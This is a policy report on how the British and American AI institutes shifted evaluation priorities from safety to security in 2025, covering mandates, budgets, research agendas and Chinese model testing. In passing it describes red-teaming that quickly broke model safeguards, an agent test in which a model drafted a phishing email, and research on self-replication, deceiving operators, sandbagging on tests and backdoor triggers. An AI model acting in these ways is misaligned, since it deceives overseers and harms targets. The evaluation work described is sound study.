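# How the 2025 shift from AI safety to AI security changed what the British and American governments ask of evaluation research

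## What the two institutes asked for before 2025

In autumn 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI systems. The British institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and standards. AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

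### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute (AISI), states that its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests or set conditions for a product's release. AISI would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

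*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published by the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 9 February 2024, described four techniques. The one that needs the fewest resources is an automated question set. When AISI researchers analysed how language models from 2021 to 2023 answered 101 microbiology questions, they found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. Such scores show a trend and help identify models for closer study, but they do not show that anyone could grow a pathogen with a model's help. In red-teaming, experts probe what a model knows and try to break its safeguards, the refusal training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Working with the company Faculty AI, AISI found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and required fairly little skill.

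Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with a model against what they achieve with existing tools such as web search. They come closest to answering the question a minister would ask, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. They are also hard to run, and AISI's early cyber work fell short of one. The security firm Trail of Bits split a cyber-attack into tasks and its experts judged how well language models did on each, but nobody measured how people performed without a model. The finding that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks therefore rested on expert opinion.

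In agent evaluations, testers give a model tools and a goal and watch how far it gets. The research group METR instructed an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered for the test. In one run, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a phishing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

The UK AI Safety Institute's tests of May 2024, described in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), separated compliance (whether the model goes along with a harmful request), correctness (whether its answer is right) and completion (whether it finishes the task). A model that readily explains how to make a toxin but gets the chemistry wrong scores high on compliance and low on correctness. That is a different problem from a model that can answer correctly but refuses until someone finds the right prompt. A language model graded some of the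 replies, and where necessary AISI compared its marks with those of human graders on a subset.

### How a government orders a measurement

A government can get such tests done without passing a law. It can hire a team and set its tasks, or sign an agreement with a developer that gives government testers access to a model, often before release. It can pay outsiders through a contract for specified work or a grant for research on a theme it chooses. It can gather outside organisations into a consortium, or join a research group in building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. It can also publish draft guidance and ask for comments, which costs little and shows researchers which measurement problems officials regard as unsolved.

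Naming a risk in a policy paper commits a government to very little. Setting up a team with a head, a budget and access to unreleased models is much better evidence that somebody in office wants the risk evaluated.

### The British institute

The Prime Minister announced AISI on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023). He launched it on 2 November, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). AISI took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April and backed with an initial £100 million. DSIT committed to continuing the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money.

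DSIT named four areas for the first evaluations. Three months later, AISI published its own version of the list.

| Area | DSIT, November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber-crime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation, weapons acquisition | Chemical and biological capabilities; offensive cyber capabilities |
| Societal impacts | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, trust in institutions, discrimination | Effects on people who interact with AI; the tasks for which people use it |
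| Loss of control, later "autonomous systems" | Deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to human intervention, building stronger systems | Self-copying online, persuading or deceiving people, building more capable models |
| Safeguards | Attacks on whole systems and on single protections; insecure model weights | Strength of protections against attempts to get round them |

The scope of AISI's misuse work narrowed between the two documents. AISI said it chose chemistry, biology and hacking because of the scale of the harm they could cause. Disinformation no longer had a misuse workstream, and persuasion moved to the work on autonomous systems. AISI was therefore concentrating on weapons and cyber-attacks a full year before it was renamed. It kept its work on societal impacts, which was led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield and had produced some early studies of bias.

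The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had no legal power to demand a model, so it relied on voluntary cooperation. It wrote in May 2024 that 11 countries and the leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI lacked the staff to test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, using the computing power used in training and the expected breadth of access as rough guides. It kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and planned to publish only some results.

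The UK institute was more open with its tools. On 10 May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source library for building and running evaluations. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* lists start-ups, academics, developers and foreign governments among the intended users, and describes the aim as a consistent approach to testing around the world. If two laboratories run the same test through the same code, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models than from the set-up. Releasing the software for free also spreads the government's way of framing a test to people it does not fund.

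In 2024 AISI opened the first British grant programme in the field, on what it called systemic AI safety, the study of how the institutions and infrastructure around AI withstand its spread. Pre-deployment testing could not cover this work. In the founding paper, DSIT had already proposed "sociotechnical" evaluations, tests of social as well as technical effects, to measure the diffuse consequences of integrating AI into society.

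By then, though, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) was describing itself mainly in terms of danger. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, defined AISI's evaluations as measurements of capabilities that may pose risks. Its *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* called AISI an organisation "for understanding AI threats".

### The American institute

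The American mandate came from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its eight principles included support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, but its orders on testing were much more specific. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to launch an initiative on benchmarks for capabilities through which AI could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity given as examples. The Energy Department had to build tools to detect whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security.

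Much of this depended on the definition of "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined it as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyber-attacks, and escaping human control through deception. Developers of these models had to report their red-team results to the Commerce Department. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

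The Vice President announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to a NIST timeline (2024). The institute was part of NIST, so it would work through measurement and voluntary guidance. NIST's strategic vision of May 2024 gave the institute two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Elsewhere NIST wrote that testing had to reflect AI's impacts on people and society as well as its accuracy, but the harmful capabilities it named were again in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

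Outside researchers could formally take part in the institute's work through its consortium, whose members NIST announced in February 2024. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, was an active member alongside companies and universities.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute described what it wanted measured most fully in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024), a draft of voluntary guidance for developers. Its seven objectives run from anticipating misuse before training to publishing reports after release, and the fourth is measurement. The draft advises developers to begin with tests that need few resources and may show a model lacks a dangerous ability, then move to more precise and resource-intensive tests if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. Before claiming that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, developers should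 confirm that a well-resourced, independent red team has tried and failed. If the red team had less time or expertise than a real attacker would, developers should say so when they interpret the result.

The institute also acknowledged in the draft that such tests could prove little. A model that looks dangerous on a simple benchmark may not look dangerous under realistic conditions. Even a real capability may not lead to harm, because an attack can also require materials, equipment and a means of distribution. The institute called methods for testing safeguards "nascent". Researchers could read that chapter as a list of problems the American government wanted solved.

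The institute's draft guidance on misuse covered weapons, cyber-attacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It explicitly left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, and referred developers to other guidance on those. NIST published some of that other guidance on the same day as the draft, 26 July 2024. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes a NIST profile of 12 risks from generative AI, including misinformation, hate speech and false output.

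More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent comments. The institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the new draft added three appendices, on evaluation methods, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cybersecurity. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) judged this version a marked improvement on the first.

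On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set the terms for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the American government and the industry. The institute planned to give the companies feedback, working closely with AISI, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test by the two institutes in its news from the end of that year.

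The security side grew further that autumn under Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI. NIST's slides on the memorandum list the institute's tasks, which include testing two frontier models within 180 days, classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and work on benchmarks. On 20 November 2024 the institute formed and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop new evaluation methods together and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological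 security to conventional military capabilities.

### Security work under a safety name

In the British AISI's founding paper, DSIT defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, damage and theft. Testing whether a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent was therefore safety work, while testing whether a spy could steal the chatbot's weights was security work. DSIT included both kinds of testing in AISI's scope.

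DSIT also gave national security as a reason for having a state institute. It argued that only governments could run evaluations on such issues, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge, and said AISI would draw on defence and intelligence specialists. The link to national security was even clearer in the United States, where a taskforce included the National Security Agency months before the American institute was renamed.

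A biological or cyber test from after the renamings is therefore weak evidence of a new demand. Better evidence would be a subject that neither institute listed in 2024, new money or staff for an old subject, or the removal of an earlier subject. In Britain, AISI had its own team studying social harms. In the United States, much of that work was done elsewhere in NIST, so a cut there could leave the American institute's testing programme almost unchanged.

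## The British renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The institute kept its initials and its parent department. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

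Kyle spoke a few days after the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign a new international agreement on AI. Mark Say, in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, noted some controversy over signs that ministers were paying less attention to safety. On 24 February Kyle explained the change again in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. He added details missing from the press release and softened it in one place.

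### What Kyle added

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had announced plans earlier that month to outlaw owning AI tools optimised for that purpose, and the team was to look for ways to stop abusers from using the technology at all. DSIT had listed cyber-crime as a risk in 2023, but none of the workstreams AISI listed in February 2024 covered ordinary crime. The creation of a new team with a partner ministry is good evidence that the government wanted AISI to measure something it had not been measuring.

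The partnerships were older than they appeared in the press release. The government announced that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation; the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR); and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's technical authority on cyber security. But AISI, Dstl and the NCSC were already contributing partners of LASR when the government launched it with an initial £8.22 million. Brian Sims's report on the launch in *Security Matters* still listed AISI under its old name. Kyle (2025) wrote in his letter to Onwurah that AISI's staff were already working with Dstl on "dual-use scientific capabilities".

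The letter, unlike the press release, also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the written statement, Kyle (2025) said that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but Britain needed to scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. He named no other country. The instruction was practical as well as diplomatic, since anyone can download and test an open-weight model without the developer's consent.

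On 5 March, the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside researchers, the first under the new name. It was for work in areas "critical to the UK's national security", including preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The second topic is close to the systemic safety research that AISI had started funding in 2024, so some researchers could have proposed much the same project under either name.

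### What he ruled out

The most quoted line of the press release is that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias had been on AISI's 2023 list, and AISI had done some early work on it, but freedom of speech had not been on either of its earlier lists.

Kyle repeated the disclaimer in the letter and wrote that the change brought AISI into line with "public expectations", but he cited no survey or other evidence of them. He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was funding "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which checks whether systems work as they should, covered safe adoption across the economy. Neither programme, as Kyle described it, involved testing frontier models before release, which only AISI could do within the department.

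He told Parliament in a written statement the same day that AISI's work "does not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias and ...". This wording was gentler. It described the present and suggested that AISI had no such work to drop, whereas the press release and the letter were about the future and implied a decision to drop it.

### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change". In the same release, the government called the announcement a "reset" and promised that the "revitalised" institute's focus would be "clearer than ever". Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, offered a way to reconcile these statements. He said the institute had focused on security from the start, and that the criminal misuse team and closer ties with the national security community were the next stage.

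Hogarth had a good case on model testing, since weapons and hacking already dominated AISI's misuse work a year before the renaming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also describes the tests since November 2023 as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety", though after the renaming AISI had a reason to stress continuity.

His remark does not fit the societal impacts team, whose subject had been on every earlier list. Kyle went further than Hogarth in the written statement, saying that the new name reflected priorities on which the team had "always focused". But three months later, AISI's staff wrote that they had "evolved and sharpened" the research programme over time, in response to changes in AI and to "government and international priorities".

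Loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is a better test of whether "security" meant something narrower than "safety". In the letter and the statement, Kyle cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. The press release had given only examples of people misusing AI, so without this correction a reader could have concluded that the government had lost interest in systems that cause harm on their own. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, posted in the following weeks, gave misuse and loss of control equal prominence.

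### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* came out on 6 May 2025 and is the fullest public account of what AISI wanted to know under its new name. AISI chose its subjects by asking whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it much worse, and whether a government body was best placed to deal with it. The table compares the agenda's headings with those AISI had published in February 2024.

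| February 2024 | May 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological capabilities | Dual-use Science | Reworded; AISI withheld the details |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber Misuse | Survived, with more than 80 automated tests |
| No heading | Criminal Misuse | New |
| Autonomous systems, including persuasion | Autonomous Systems | Survived; persuasion went to Human Influence |
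| Societal impacts | Societal Resilience; Human Influence | Old heading vanished; two new ones cover part of it |
| Safeguards | Safeguard Analysis | Survived, now listed among "solutions" |
| No heading | Control; Alignment | New |
| No heading | Science of Evaluations; Capabilities Post-Training | New headings for testing methods |

AISI called Societal Resilience "a new research activity for 2025", which is only partly true. Its 2024 list had already included the tasks for which people use AI, and the new team was to track how businesses, organisations and individuals were using it. But the purpose was now to look for society-wide risks, such as overreliance on AI, market instability caused by interacting agents, job losses that threaten the economy, and failures in critical infrastructure. The list of risks omits bias, discrimination and privacy but includes mass dissemination of AI-generated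 content, which brings back part of the old disinformation work under a different heading.

Human Influence fits the new name less well. AISI planned laboratory studies of persuasion, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. It also wanted to know whether people who take advice from a model on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. This is social research of the kind DSIT had proposed in 2023, but the press release gave no indication that the institute would fund it.

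The same goes for the new work on control and alignment. Control means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it cannot do serious damage even if its aims are wrong. The alignment team set out to find ways of keeping AI systems honest as they become more capable than people. Although AISI had dropped "safety" from its name, it described itself in the agenda as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research".

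The criminal misuse team started more modestly. AISI and government partners wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, including one about embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. Researchers reworded the questions to make a large dataset and tested various models on it. A language model then sorted the replies into refusals, substantial help and insubstantial help. AISI admitted that these tests used only text, allowed only a single exchange and measured only compliance. It also planned to test for uplift by comparing models' work on longer tasks with that of people using internet search.

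Much of the agenda is addressed to people outside government. AISI said it hoped to "galvanise other research bodies" and attract funding to the field. Most chapters end with a list of unanswered questions, and a laboratory looking for a British sponsor in 2025 could have planned several years of work from these lists. In cyber security, AISI wanted simulated company networks on which to test agents, and human uplift studies with novices, which its early cyber work had lacked. It also wanted better statistics for tests with few data points, and ways to detect when a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

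AISI wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims because of their sensitivity, so it may have been studying topics that are missing from its published agenda. On bias, however, the agenda is consistent with what Kyle had told Parliament.

### Budget and staff

The figure of £66 million a year that often appears in descriptions of AISI comes from DSIT's research allocations for 2025–26, published on 4 April 2025 (DSIT, 2025). It was a little under 0.5% of the £13.9 billion that DSIT allocated. DSIT called the money "continued investment".

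The £66 million figure is correct only for that year. In the plans of 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) set AISI's budget at £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, about 9% lower before inflation. According to a footnote, the money was meant "to maintain current operations". The four-year total of £240 million matches what Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities* had reported from the Spending Review in June 2025. In June 2026, after the first £60 million year had begun, AISI's website still advertised £66 million "per financial year".

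DSIT's tables start in 2025–26, so they cannot show whether AISI got more or less money than in its last year under the old name. The words "continued" and "maintain" suggest that ministers were not paying for a bigger institute. The tables also give planned figures, and DSIT warned in October that actual spending might differ.

In October 2026, 20 months after the renaming, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, twice its planned annual budget, along with £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, does not say over what period the money will be spent. It links the announcement to growing concern about cyber risks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Events in 2026 are a more likely cause of the increase than the renaming.

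AISI's staff grew throughout, but the dates of the published counts do not closely match February 2025. A parliamentary answer carried by Parallel Parliament put the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, at 14 researchers. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of an AISI strategist, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. The larger total presumably includes policy and operations staff as well as researchers.

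### Criticism and the government's answer

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with Dstl as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that these models introduce risks to military systems because they have cyber vulnerabilities and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would clear the models for use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

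The press release is weak evidence for the first part of this. In it, the government said that AISI and Dstl would assess the risks of frontier AI, but did not mention AISI approving models for the armed forces. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. The government's Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, made the agreement, but the deal still gave ministers a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models AISI tests.

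Others thought AISI was moving away from safety altogether. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* made that case in its headline, but the agenda published that May counts against it, because it included new teams on control and alignment. In October 2025, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, replacing the founding director, Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called the appointment a step "toward security and defense and away from safety". One interim appointment is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and by June 2026 AISI's research director was Chris Summerfield, who had led the societal impacts work.

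Khlaaf's statement does not mention bias. The government's answer on the loss of societal work was still that other people were responsible for that work, as Kyle's letter had said. Ministers gave a similar answer about newer harms. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister responded to concerns about sexualised images produced by the chatbot Grok by saying that a number of those cases were already illegal and promising to enforce the law. Enforcement may be a sensible way to punish the harm, but it does not measure, before a model is released, how readily it will produce such images.

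### AISI's priorities by late 2026

Ministers have tended to describe AISI more narrowly than AISI describes itself. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory powers, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government by listing AISI's priorities as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and autonomous systems. AISI had used the same four examples in the introduction to its agenda. Her answer left out AISI's two social headings, but AISI's website still listed both in June 2026, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy.

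AISI kept working on chemistry, biology and crime, although the website's list, which it presented as a set of examples, omitted them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists biology, chemistry and human influence among the areas tested, and AISI published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material in December 2025. In October 2026, the front page of the AI Security Institute's website prominently featured a comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and a study of how chatbots persuade people. Alignment had gained political support too. In a debate on national security that June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister named it as work the government was supporting "in particular".

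AISI's place in government changed more in the summer of 2026 than it had in February 2025. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reported. DSIT was the department that Kyle had said would look after bias. The Sovereign AI unit went to a new business and science department, so the people who test AI companies no longer share a department with the people who make deals with them. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models.

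AISI's leadership changed in the following weeks. In August, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, would be its director. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, would become its vice-chair and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

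Parliament wanted evidence from AISI on subjects well outside security. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI staff for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. The request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee complained in writing that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. By October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) was describing the institute as on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

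## The American conversion of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the US AI Safety Institute's mandate, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation ended developers' duty to send their red-team results to the Commerce Department, but the institute continued to operate inside NIST.

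Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American "dominance" in AI. He also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and asked for an action plan within 180 days. He did not mention the institute, but the review covered its most detailed instructions. These were in the National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which Biden had issued to fulfil a section of the revoked order.

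The institute's staff then missed the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), which relied on unnamed sources, the administration cancelled their trips and also dropped plans to send other officials from the Commerce Department and Homeland Security. The absence is therefore weak evidence that the administration was singling out the institute.

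Later that month, reports of layoffs at NIST caused more alarm. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

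The new name nearly kept the word "safety", as that headline indicates. Two sources told Axios about the planned name, and one of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. By June the name no longer included "safety", and the international work had become defending American companies against foreign regulation.

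### Lutnick's six tasks

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. CAISI would stay in NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

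Biden had already given the institute almost the same role. His *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents, made the institute the primary contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The memorandum is the best baseline for Lutnick's six tasks because it lists what Biden wanted the institute to test, but it does not prove that the institute carried out all of his orders.

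CAISI was to work with other parts of NIST on ways to measure and improve AI systems' security, and to help industry write voluntary standards. This calls for research on how well a system resists attack, with methods that different laboratories can repeat. The institute had already produced two drafts of guidance on misuse, and Biden had ordered guidance on testing whether safeguards work. Biden had also wanted advice on "societal risks", such as people using models to harass or impersonate others, which Lutnick did not ask for.

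CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The institute already did this work, and Biden had named the same three subjects. But he had also named "system autonomy", the capacity of AI systems to act without human direction, and told the institute to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Lutnick mentioned none of these. He also left out the word "pre-deployment", although nothing in his wording prevented CAISI from testing models before release. He added private evaluators to the organisations CAISI could sign agreements with, which gave testing companies a possible way into government work.

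**American and adversary systems.** Lutnick wanted CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. The capability tests could build on benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning that Biden had ordered from the institute. Measuring adoption is closer to market analysis, and could involve counting downloads or finding out which products run on foreign models. Biden had asked his economic advisers to assess the competitive position of American AI companies, but he had not asked the institute to rank countries.

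**Backdoors and malign influence.** Lutnick also asked CAISI to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to find one because testers do not know the trigger, so researchers need ways to search for triggers or inspect the model's internals. To measure political influence, testers have to choose sensitive questions and decide what a fair answer would be, much as researchers do when they measure bias. Biden had asked several agencies to study how AI might make critical infrastructure vulnerable, but he had not told the institute to look for hostile intent in foreign models. Lutnick's request was therefore largely new, and it led to CAISI's later reports on Chinese models.

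Lutnick told CAISI to develop methods and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The institute had been doing this since November 2024 through its TRAINS taskforce. In a fact sheet on the 2024 memorandum, the White House had also promised it better ways to work with the intelligence, defence and energy agencies. Biden's instructions were more exact than Lutnick's, which set no deadlines. Biden required agencies to share their test results with the institute within 30 days and gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities.

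**Foreign regulation.** Lutnick told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure American "dominance" of international standards. Standards work can involve research, since a standard needs a method that others can repeat, but opposing another country's regulation is diplomacy. The instruction reversed the position of May 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce said it wanted to develop the rules for AI "in concert with our partners around the world" and the institute planned to bring foreign safety institutes together near San Francisco, according to NIST. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, lists CAISI's tasks but leaves out the opposition to foreign regulation.

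### What "demonstrable" could mean

Lutnick named biosecurity as an example of a demonstrable risk, although a strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude it, because nobody can safely make a dangerous pathogen to prove the risk. He must therefore have been willing to accept indirect evidence, such as question sets, expert judgement or human uplift studies.

That looser reading would also cover many subjects he did not name. For example, testers can watch an AI agent try to copy itself in a closed computer environment, or check whether it lies to its operator. The word would exclude only risks that nobody can yet test, such as those predicted for systems much more capable than today's.

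Bias is also demonstrable, since a researcher can give a model two job applications that differ only in the applicants' names and compare the replies. Such a test falls outside Lutnick's second task however "demonstrable" is defined, because he limited that task to national security.

The word "demonstrable" may matter most for new risks. Biden had let the institute add "other risks as appropriate", but a researcher who wanted CAISI to take up a new risk in 2025 might first have had to demonstrate it convincingly. Such a requirement would favour cyber security, where testers can put a model on a practice network and see whether it breaks in. It would be harder on fields that need government money to develop their first good test. Lutnick did not say who would decide whether a risk was demonstrable.

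### The standards that no longer applied

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated under the guise of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he said CAISI would ensure that commercial systems remained secure to "our national security standards". The following day, Paulo Carvão (2025), a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

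The two sentences are consistent if "these standards" means censorship and regulation, and the national security standards are separate. Even on that reading, it is unclear what Lutnick was removing. The institute's guidance and testing agreements were voluntary, and Trump had already revoked the reporting duty in January. Biden's memorandum listed freedom of expression among the rights that AI might put at risk, and it did not tell the institute to censor anything.

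Lutnick's remark therefore changed no rule binding developers, though it may have changed what researchers thought was worth proposing. A group that studied misinformation or hate speech could reasonably conclude that the Commerce Department would regard its work as censorship. NIST's rewritten instructions to members of the institute's research consortium are better evidence of that shift than his remark.

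### What the AI Action Plan gave CAISI

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The text reproduced as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) names CAISI in 17 recommended actions. One appears twice, so there are 16 separate assignments.

| Subject | What the White House recommended | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Test frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship; publish results as appropriate | Leads |
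| Foreign AI projects | Collect and share intelligence on projects that may affect national security | One of five partners |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a technology development programme | Partner; the defence research agency DARPA leads |
| Hackathon | Recruit academics to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over use and vulnerabilities | Joint organiser |
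| Agencies' own evaluations | Publish guidelines and resources for federal agencies | Works with the rest of NIST |
| Evaluation meetings | Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year | Convenes |
| Protection of AI companies | Help developers guard against hackers, insiders and other threats | Shares the lead |
| High-security data centres | Write technical standards | Shares the lead |
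| Threat information | Set up a centre for sharing AI security threats across critical infrastructure | Partner; Homeland Security leads |
| AI in intelligence agencies | Publish a standard on AI assurance | Adviser |
| Incident response | Add AI to the standards and methods of response teams | Works with the rest of NIST |
| Government cyber-incident playbooks | Require security chiefs to consult CAISI and other officials | Adviser |
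| National security risks | Evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers | Leads |
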